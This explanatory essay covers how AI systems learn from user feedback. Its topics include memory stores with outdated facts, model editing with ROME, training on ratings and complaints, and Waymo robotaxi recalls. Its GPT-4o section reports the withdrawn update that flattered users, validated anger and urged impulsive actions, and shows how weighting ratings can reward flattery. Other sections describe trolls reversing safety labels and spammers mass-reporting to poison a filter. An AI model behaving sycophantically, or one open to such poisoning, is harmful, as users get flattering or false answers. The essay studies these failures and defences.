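These are average success rates over the four attempts. On the first attempt, Mistral Large solved six tasks without memory, five in the experience condition and nine in the instruction condition. By the fourth, it solved 14 with experience and 23 with instruction, while the number it solved without memory stayed roughly the same. With instruction, it also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with five with experience.

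Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers to tasks it would meet again, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and each model's memory also helped the other model. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read the memory Sonnet had built, and Sonnet's rose to 31.4% when it read Mistral Large's memory.

The objection still seems partly right. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts were hardly better than the baseline. The lessons mostly helped with the task they came from. That would be good enough for the clinic, because many people will ask for the same address.

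The researchers did not test how well the method tolerates wrong feedback, which they say was outside the study's scope. An automatic evaluator delivered every verdict and correction without error. Each condition ran only once.

The nearest test of noisy feedback used an earlier system. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) trained a model to fix errors in step-by-step plans using comments such as "Get in a car before driving". The model produced exactly the expected repair 38% of the time with the right comment, but only 3% of the time with an irrelevant comment from a similar plan. A version trained without comments managed 3.5%, so by this measure irrelevant feedback removed almost the whole benefit but did little further damage. The irrelevant comments were still true, and a plausible false correction might be much worse.

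### When the old address is still there

Suppose the memory store holds both the clinic's old address and its new one. Many stores search by similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and returns the entries whose lists are closest to the question's. The question "Where is the clinic now?" doesn't include either street name, so both entries match about equally well.

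*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested search on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version of a fact, the search ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time.

Putting the newer of the two closest entries first raised the share of searches that returned the current fact first from 46.4% to 92.5%. But when a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered from the results, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%. Both models still received the old fact alongside the new one, without dates. Qwen's result depended heavily on the order of the entries, and when that order was reversed, its accuracy rose instead of falling.

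In Murshed's comparison, Qwen answered 98.3% of questions correctly from a store with superseded facts deleted and 32.7% from one that kept them, although both stores returned the same first result for every question. When Murshed showed Qwen the year of each entry, it scored 98.3% with both. Adding dates takes little work, so a deployer should probably try it first, as long as the dates are reliable.

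*TEPA* (2026) found a similar benefit on another set of changed facts. Replacing old entries gave 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. A simple rule of using the latest entry did as well as the more elaborate method the paper proposes.

To replace an entry, the system has to recognise that two sentences concern the same fact. For facts about a clinic, this is easy when both sentences use its full name. In StaleBench, a store that matched exact names put the current fact first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% when later statements used shortened names. Matching approximate names, both when saving entries and when reading the question, raised the latter figure to 83.1%. A real store would also have to match descriptions such as "the surgery by the old cinema", which the benchmark did not include.

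A newly received entry may contain older information than the entries already stored. If someone uploads a 2024 leaflet with a clinic's old address a week after the clinic moves, a system that uses the last entry received will go back to giving the old address. Each entry needs two dates, one for when the system received it and one for when the fact was true.

Overwriting also makes mistakes hard to undo. If a program confuses the Elm Street clinic with the Elm Street dentist and replaces the dentist's address, the correct address is lost. Marking an old entry as invalid keeps it available for repair, but the search has to use the mark. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed tested on 150 facts, marked most outdated entries correctly, but its default search ignored the marks. That search put the current fact first 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the search used the marks.

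### How long should a correction last?

A later message can suggest that a stored fact is out of date without mentioning that fact. If a user says that builders are turning the old clinic into flats, the clinic's stored address on Elm Street is probably out of date, even though nobody has given a new one.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 situations of this kind with details about users' lives. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When a new message implied that a detail itself had changed, such as the user's home city, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. But when a question was worded as if the old fact were still true, the model rejected that premise only 30% of the time. Newer models may do better.

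Most of the dedicated memory systems scored below 10%. When new information arrived, LightMem, the strongest of them, searched for related entries and found the outdated one about 60% of the time. It then classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so both the old and new facts stayed in memory.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks what has become outdated as soon as new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It marks entries as active or stale, and marks a detail as unknown when the old value is unsafe to use but there is no settled replacement. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. When an ordinary request depended on a change but didn't mention it, the prototype still acted on the change only 32% to 43% of the time.

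"Unknown" is a useful status for the clinic's address. If the city knows that the clinic has left Elm Street but not where it went, the chatbot should stop giving the old address.

Facts can also go out of date when nobody says anything at all. An expiry rule can limit the damage, and a reasonable one depends on how often each kind of fact changes. Suppose that a clinic moves once every ten years on average and changes its opening hours once a year, both at steady rates. After t years, the probability that an entry is still right is e^(−t/10) for the address and e^(−t) for the hours. To keep this above 95%, the city would need to check the address about every six months and the hours about every 19 days. (The rates are invented.)

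When a correction expires on a map, the map usually goes back to showing the ordinary road. When one expires in a language model, the original mistake can return. For example, if a clinic has moved from Elm Street to Oak Road, the model's weights still associate it with Elm Street, so deleting the correction automatically could bring back the old address. When the correction is due to expire, the system should instead ask someone to confirm it and, in the meantime, tell users when staff last checked the address. A correction about a temporary closure can expire automatically, because the clinic's normal status is right again once the closure ends.

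### Editing the weights

Model editing tries to change one fact without retraining the whole model. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of the model as a lookup table. A list of numbers k* represents the subject, here the Elm Street clinic. The model multiplies k* by a matrix of weights, W, and the result, Wk*, affects what it writes about the clinic. The editor first finds a result, v*, that makes the model answer "Oak Road". It then replaces W with

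W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C describes how inputs to this part of the model usually vary, and its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from common inputs. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so this part of the model now produces the result the editor wanted.

The same change affects other subjects to some extent. For another subject, k, the result moves by v* − Wk* multiplied by

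k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

This fraction measures the overlap between the two subjects. If it is 0, the edit has no effect on the second subject, and if it is 0.5, the second subject gets half the change. An edit to the clinic's address could therefore alter what the model says about a nearby pharmacy that it represents similarly. The edit could also fail to update the answer to "Which bus goes to the clinic?", because the formula doesn't account for the consequences of the move.

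Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested them with 100 edits in models that fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. The benchmark checks six things, which in the clinic's case would be roughly as follows:

- Does the model draw direct conclusions from the move, such as that the library on Oak Road now has a clinic next door?
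- Does it combine the new address with what it knows about Oak Road, such as the nearest bus stop?
- Does it give the right street when asked where a doctor at the clinic works?
- Does it give the new address when the question uses another name for the clinic?
- Does it still list the clinic's second branch, which hasn't moved?
- Does it leave the clinic's phone number alone?

Among the edits that worked, the edited models did at least as well on these checks as the weaker of two conventional models. But the benchmark scores each model only on its own successful edits, so a method that succeeds on just the easiest edits can look better than one that also handles harder ones. For this reason, the paper draws no stronger conclusion about related facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) examines whether ripple effects can be predicted from how entangled facts are inside a model.

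Many edits in a row create a further risk, because each one can slightly disturb those before it. Suppose each later edit has an overlap of 0.02 with the clinic, and all the edits are the same size and push in unrelated directions. After 2,000 edits, the clinic's result would have drifted by about 0.02 × √2,000, or 0.9 times the size of the original correction. The chatbot could easily lose the new address, even though no single edit did much harm. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why testing an edit only on the day it is made is not enough. The masked-diffusion study also measured general performance after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 edits, which is closer to what a city's chatbot would face over several years.

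An editor can save a copy of W and restore it later, but this also removes every edit made since the copy was saved. Withdrawing only the clinic's correction would therefore mean restoring the copy and repeating the other edits. A directory record is a much better choice for an address that may change again.

### Who should get the correction?

A report that the clinic has moved matters to everyone who asks about it. A report such as "I can't use the stairs at the clinic" matters to one user, and "closed on Fridays" may apply to only one branch. A memory store can record where and to whom each report applies by giving each entry an owner, a place and a list of who may see it. The city could show a new report to its sender immediately and to everyone else after verification, as Waze does with road closures.

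Labels alone may not stop an agent from using entries that don't apply. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see several users' preferences. The system labelled each preference with its owner and gave the current user's preferences priority, but agents still applied other people's. In one case, a user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, and the agent got the order wrong after seeing that someone else had ordered the drink hot. Giving the model only the entries that apply is safer.

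A change to the weights has no such filter, so training has to teach the model when the change applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method called SLIFT, which divides each message into separate points and sorts them by how widely they should apply. Suppose a user asks for directions to the clinic and then replies, "It's moved to Oak Road. Mention the step-free entrance too. And will it rain tomorrow?" The new address is a Fix, which every correct answer needs. The entrance is a Spec, an addition that suits some requests. The weather question is Null, because it gives no guidance on how to write directions.

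A point is a Fix if every fully correct answer to the request satisfies it, and a Spec if some but not all of them do. In practice, the original model sorts the points by following written instructions.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model. The first learns from Fixes. At each word of the logged answer, training reduces

D(G ‖ H) + λD(G ‖ B)

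where D measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are. G comes from the model with the adapter, H from the original model when it can see the Fix, and B from the original model when it can't. The first term teaches the adapted model to answer as though the correction were in the conversation. The second, weighted by λ, limits how much else changes.

The second adapter handles Specs. It reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or gives guidance on what to add. For example, it might suggest adding the step-free entrance when a wheelchair user asks for directions, but not when they ask about opening hours.

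On MemoryBench, a benchmark that uses simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. In a separate test, Ministral trained on real users' feedback with the full method followed explicit instructions 69.7% of the time. Sending both Fixes and Specs through the first adapter lowered this to 67.6%. Leaving out the examples that taught the second adapter when not to intervene lowered it to 57.6%, so those examples mattered more than handling Fixes and Specs separately.

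These tests measured the general quality of answers, not whether a model adopted reports of changed facts. SLIFT's categories describe which requests a change applies to, but not which users or dates, so it would probably treat the clinic's move as a permanent correction for everyone. Its sorting also doesn't check whether the move happened. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in only about half of the real conversations they examined, compared with 97% of the simulated ones, which makes it harder to train on large volumes of real feedback.

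### A false entry in a shared memory

Suppose the first report was wrong and the clinic never moved. If the chatbot used the report only in that conversation, the mistake would mislead one person. If the report changed a shared entry that stayed wrong for ten days, and 200 people a day asked about the clinic, the chatbot would give out the wrong address 2,000 times. The person who made the report may never use the chatbot again, which could leave nobody who knows about the mistake to correct it.

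The false entry can also appear better supported than it is. Spark counts a new contribution that repeats an existing entry as further evidence for it. If people get the wrong address from the chatbot and repeat it in their own messages, the system could count its own mistake as several reports, which is the same error as counting copied road reports separately. Spark also summarises groups of old entries into new ones, so deleting the original might leave the false address in a summary.

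*Rosetta Memory* (2026), which studies memory shared between different models, warns that a system may preserve an incorrect entry, reword it more authoritatively and pass it to other models. The paper did not measure this effect, but it is plausible because useful lessons transferred between Mistral and Sonnet, and false ones presumably can too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that bad content can also spread through shared files and messages between agents, so cleaning one store may not remove every copy.

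The safeguards with the best evidence deal with outdated entries. Showing dates, respecting marks that an entry is invalid, and blocking facts of unknown status all improved answers in tests by Murshed or by Chao and colleagues. But a false report can have a recent date and be marked active, and neither study shows that these safeguards would catch it.

Spark has several safeguards against bad entries. It filters out malicious or low-value contributions, and in the banking study the agent could save lessons only after a task had ended. If the agent had failed and didn't know the right answer, it could record only what to avoid. These precautions are sensible, but Tablan and colleagues did not run the system without them or feed it false corrections, so the safeguards' effect is unknown.

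Rosetta Memory recommends that important decisions rely on information people can verify independently, with rewritten memories used only as supporting evidence. The city could keep the clinic's confirmed address in its directory and link the memory entry to it. Each entry should also record who reported it, who checked it and which later entries used it. If the clinic then phones to say it is still on Elm Street, staff can correct the directory and find the summaries that repeated the mistake.

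## What goes wrong when user feedback trains the model?

A company that trains a chatbot on reactions from millions of people can't check each one the way a city can phone a clinic before changing its address in a directory. Often the company can't tell which reactions concern facts. Mistakes also spread further in training than in a directory, where a wrong entry affects questions about one clinic. A bad pattern in the feedback can change how the model answers everything.

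### Turning reactions into training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might estimate whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The result depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each.

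Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply one of these signals. A rating doesn't contain the right answer, but many ratings can reveal it. Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning*, trained a model on questions about well-known people and then moved it to questions about cooking, where it learned only whether each answer it tried was right or wrong. Each answer y counted in training with a weight ω, where

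log ω = ±β − log q(y)

The sign is plus for a right answer and minus for a wrong one, β sets how strongly feedback counts, and q(y) is the probability of trying answer y. Subtracting log q(y) stops the answers that the model already tries most often from dominating the training.

The model's score on cooking questions, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, rose from 39.8 to 49.7. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 50.6. But a program, rather than real users, rated the model's answers by comparing them with the correct ones, so it never made a mistake. It also rated 50 sampled answers to each question, which no chatbot user will do.

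People also give feedback within the conversation itself, when they repeat a question, point out an error or supply a correction. A second language model can search old chats for these reactions and turn them into training examples.

Ratings are ambiguous training data because users can give the same rating for different reasons. If 100 people give the directions to a clinic a thumbs-down, the training program receives 100 identical signals, even though some people may have found an empty building while others wanted a shorter answer, were angry about the waiting time or pressed the button for fun.

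Written complaints have a similar problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort complaints from real chats. The model classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In one example of the rest, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which is a good reason to change that user's recipe but not everyone's.

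### What users notice that models miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues still argue that developers undervalue user feedback. Earlier work had found it too noisy to be much use, partly because automatic judges preferred answers that a model had rewritten without the feedback, but Don-Yehiya's team suspected that the judges were at fault.

The experiment began with 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by planting a different kind of error in each version, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without simulated feedback. The table shows how often they repaired the planted error.

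| Model | No feedback | Told only that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

For Qwen, the paper elsewhere gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with a full correction, which is about the same gain. A bare "that's wrong", roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, gave only about a third of the benefit of a full correction.

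The researchers also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that applied to all users. Gemini dealt with the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

The researchers tested the judges on cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model acting as judge, should have preferred that answer every time. On the real conversations, it did so in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Compared with rewriting with feedback, rewriting without it tended to improve style more and substance less, and the judge seemed to reward style. The judge was also worse at recognising repairs that a model could not have made alone. Using such a judge to choose training examples could therefore discard the corrections that users were best placed to give.

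The title somewhat overstates the result, since Gemini found 70% of the real problems without help. The evidence from real chats is also weaker than the evidence from planted errors. When people checked the automatic verdicts on whether an answer had dealt with a problem, agreement was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on the real chats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those verdicts measured whether the new answer did what the user asked, so a model that adopted a user's false claim could count as having fixed something.

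Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested rewritten answers without training a model on them, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. In an older project, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in 2022 and used the conversations and user feedback to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Human evaluators preferred the successor, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), but problems remained in the later conversations.

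### When "thank you" teaches a failure

Positive reactions can do more harm than complaints. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small language models that trained every night on their own work from that day. In the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B with an adapter attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, searching for products that matched customers' requests. Kongsilp varied the method for deciding which attempts were good enough to learn from. A separate test scored the model from 0 to 100 on 50 tasks that it never trained on.

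The model started at about 13. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs, from several experiments.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 14 | Not tested |
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model's own judgment | 27 | Not tested |
| The model's own judgment after reading the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
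| A second model that read the user's reaction | 22.5 | Not tested |
| A stricter version that ignored unclear reactions | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

When the model judged itself, it improved quickly, averaging 55 after a week, then lost about half of that in the next. The second model averaged 22.5 across five runs. Two runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

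In those three runs, the second model had scored polite replies as successes. One simulated shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the shopping model bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second model gave the failed attempt the top score, and it became a training example. One to three such examples on the first night were enough to ruin a run.

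The stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% before. Four of its five runs were still at 53 to 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after the user politely gave up once on the first night.

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples usually had lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence, since every run began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader of reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those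 seven ended with a score of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

Keeping failures out of the examples did not prevent a decline over a longer period. The four good runs of the stricter version fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their examples were failures. They had only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

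Users can also sincerely give wrong feedback. In a customer-service test, one customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed to do it, but the customer couldn't see the booking database and thanked it warmly. Of the conversations that the stricter reader accepted as successes, 80% were failures. The larger of the two models tested (1.7 billion weights) fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. Even training on true successes lowered its completion rate to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one kind of task. Each of these averages covers only three runs.

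All the users were simulated, and the models were far smaller than those behind the main chatbots. In the shop, the model mostly learned simply to complete a purchase, and "collapse" meant that it stopped buying things. A subtler skill might not disappear so suddenly. Companies also normally test a model before releasing it, which Kongsilp's nightly loop did not do.

Still, the timing problem applies to any report about the world. Someone who asks for the clinic's address says thank you before setting off, and finds out an hour later that the address is wrong. The thanks goes into the training data as approval of the old address. If the developer waits for complaints, it will catch some of these errors, but many people will just ring the clinic instead.

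Kongsilp's results don't contradict those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who removed positive feedback and studied complaints. A complaint that names an error gives a model something to check, while thanks may only mean that the conversation is over. Developers should probably treat the two very differently, and count approval only when the user could see the result.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

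On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

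The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said such ratings were often useful but could favour agreeable answers, and that they had probably amplified the problem. In its early assessment, each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI had written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

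A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

honest: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Training favours the honest answer as long as w, the weight on user ratings, is below 0.375, and favours flattery above that. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.) Giving the ratings more weight can therefore cause this shift even if they are as accurate as before.

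OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Results from its automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped cause the fault. If people like being flattered, they will rate flattering answers highly in the trial as well as in the training data. An independent check would have needed to measure something else, such as whether the model kept a correct answer when a user disagreed.

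OpenAI's account covers flattery and bad advice but not factual errors. The same user feedback could plausibly also make a model more likely to accept a false report.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions and users' long-term satisfaction. These measures address misleading ratings from honest users.

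### Trolls and spammers

Other users mislead on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for people aged 18 to 24. It was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group but didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that people had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had then learned the phrases. Tay may have learned less from its users than people usually assume, since repeating a sentence on command requires no learning.

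Meta's researchers later measured how much trolls could damage a model that does learn from users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a program on labels from simulated users to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. With honest users, it was wrong 4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, it was wrong 31% of the time.

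The best defence in this test was to check each user's whole record. The researchers split the data into parts. For each part, they trained a program on all the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels in that part. They discarded everything from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the individual labels that disagreed from the remaining users. The error rate was 12%, compared with 19% when they judged each label without considering who had supplied it. If they had known exactly which labels were false, the error rate would have been 8%.

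A similar method, which combined each message's score with the user's average, also did better than judging messages one by one when tested on 527 real messages sent to BlenderBot 3. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to filter future training data by user.

One kind of troll defeated all these methods by submitting only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelling them all safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% against this attack, and the methods that used each person's record did worse, at 28% to 38%. The program's training data included no such messages with the right label, so the program had no good basis for detecting the wrong labels.

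A spammer can mislead a filter that learns from user reports by reporting his spam as legitimate mail. He can open accounts at an email provider, send them his advertisements and mark each one "not spam". If 100 real customers report a message as spam and 1,000 of his accounts report it as legitimate, a filter that counts every report equally will count 91% of them in favor of letting it through. The provider could give less weight to accounts that are new or that mostly receive mail from one sender, though a patient spammer can make his accounts look ordinary.

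Outsiders can't easily tell how well current products resist dishonest feedback. Google Maps can restrict accounts that send too many alerts. OpenAI has described its pre-release tests, but neither of its two explanations of the GPT-4o update mentions a filter for dishonest ratings. Companies have some reason to keep such rules secret, since publishing them would also inform attackers.

Filtering by user can also discard correct reports when the world changes. Just after the clinic moves, everyone who reports the new address disagrees with a model trained on older data. If the filter treats disagreement as a sign of trolling, it will discard the users who are right, especially those who report the most changes. A developer could reduce this problem by having a person check reports on which unconnected users suddenly agree before the filter removes them.

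### How many rounds of correction?

A system that gets user feedback only when it is wrong may take a long time to improve, even if every complaint is honest and correct. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, using a mathematical model that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988.

A learner proposes a complete set of answers, h. The correct set is c. If users accept h, the process stops. Otherwise they return one question, x, for which h(x) ≠ c(x), and its correct answer. The learner then proposes a new set. Each round represents releasing a model, receiving a complaint and updating the model.

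Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 roads is closed and that every map the learner proposes must mark one road as closed. The learner marks Elm Street, but the closed road is Oak Road. The map now has two errors, because Elm Street is really open and Oak Road is really closed. If a user reports only that Elm Street is open, the learner can rule out just one road. In the worst case, users keep reporting only that the marked road is open, and this continues for 999 rounds. If users are equally likely to report either error, each report has a 50% chance of identifying Oak Road, so the learner needs only about two reports on average.

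To rule out the worst case, Braverman and colleagues assume that complaints are symmetric, meaning that users would choose each question with the same probability if h and c changed places. Picking complaints at random from the errors meets this condition, as does always reporting the simplest error.

The proof for random complaints is fairly short. Let V be the set of proposals that fit every correction so far. When a complaint arrives, h and c give different answers to the question, so at most one of those answers can be the one given by more than half of V. If no more than half of V gives the correct answer, the correction eliminates at least half of V. The learner can choose its proposals, partly at random, so that this happens with a probability of at least 50% in each round, whatever the truth is. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 possibilities to one, which takes at most about 20 rounds on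 average.

For symmetric complaints in general, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, d. This is the largest possible depth of a tree of questions, each with two possible answers, in which every path of answers fits at least one proposal. In the road example, d is 1 however many roads there are, so about two reports are enough.

If users only flag an answer as wrong, the learner can need many more rounds. With k possible answers to each question, the upper limit grows in proportion to

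d × k × log k

and for some problems no method can do substantially better. The clinic gives a simple illustration. If it could be at any of 100 equally likely addresses, one correction settles the matter, while a learner that receives only flags will give out about 50 wrong addresses on average before it finds the right one. With just two possible answers, such as open and closed, a flag is as good as a correction.

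This is a strong argument for asking "What should it say?" after a thumbs-down. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so 20 rounds at that pace would take about four years. In practice, a company receives far more than one complaint between updates, so it should need fewer rounds, but it can't use the extra complaints well if they don't include the right answer.

The symmetry assumption can fail on a real map. Every driver who reaches a missed closure discovers it, but a false closure keeps drivers off the road, so they don't see that it is open. On the A9, the people who followed the diversion never found out that the road was open. A map could therefore correct its missed closures quickly but keep its false ones for days.

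The model also requires the truth to stay consistent with every earlier correction. If a user correctly reports that Elm Street is open and the street closes a month later, the learner has already ruled out "closed" and will never propose it again. A learner that tracks changing conditions must let old corrections expire, and users may then have to repeat some of them.

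## How do people redirect a driverless car that misreads the road?

Unlike a navigation app, a driverless car can sense the road, using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It may still need help from people who know that a street has flooded or closed. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recalled thousands of cars over hazards that people on the spot could recognise. In at least one of these cases, the car's sensors had detected the hazard too.

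Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it carries out this kind of recall by changing the software remotely or restricting where the cars may drive, without bringing them back to a garage.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. RTTNews' *Waymo recalls 3800 robotaxis due to flood risk* (2026) reported that floodwater had washed an empty robotaxi into a creek, but didn't give a date or place.

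According to the filing, cars on faster roads might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane of this kind. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. One possible explanation is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, since the driver behind may not react in time, and most standing water is shallow enough that slowing down and driving on is reasonable.

A car's sensors may also reveal little about how deep muddy water is, but someone who lives nearby may know that the road dips there. That person's report would be useful even if the car had already detected the water.

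The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The company filed it on 30 April for 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Waymo evidently learned of the incident within hours, but its filing doesn't explain how. The car had no passenger to report it, so the news could have come from the car's own data, a remote worker or somebody in San Antonio.

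These limits made cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not correct how they responded to one. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A map restriction works only if someone has predicted where the water will collect. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished a permanent fix.

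### Closed freeway ramps

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo described these zones as "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so whoever planned the work knew about the closures before the cars arrived. Waymo didn't mention in the report whether anyone had given it the plans.

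Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second failure could happen even if the software identified the cones correctly. For example, it might steer between cones on one side because it rated a lorry merging from the other side as the greater danger.

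Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo when it entered a construction zone in May. He told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. On 19 May, a user on X wrote that his Waymo had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026).

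The Field Safety Committee met the same day and restricted freeway driving again. The filing mentions neither passengers nor police, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee heard what passengers or police reported or the company relied on its own data. Passengers clearly noticed the problem while it was happening, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that their noticing it changed the car's behaviour.

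Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. By 29 June, 79 days after the first Phoenix incident, every driverless car had the update. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slow down if they might be inside one.

The problem returned within about three months. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, summarises a later filing that lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

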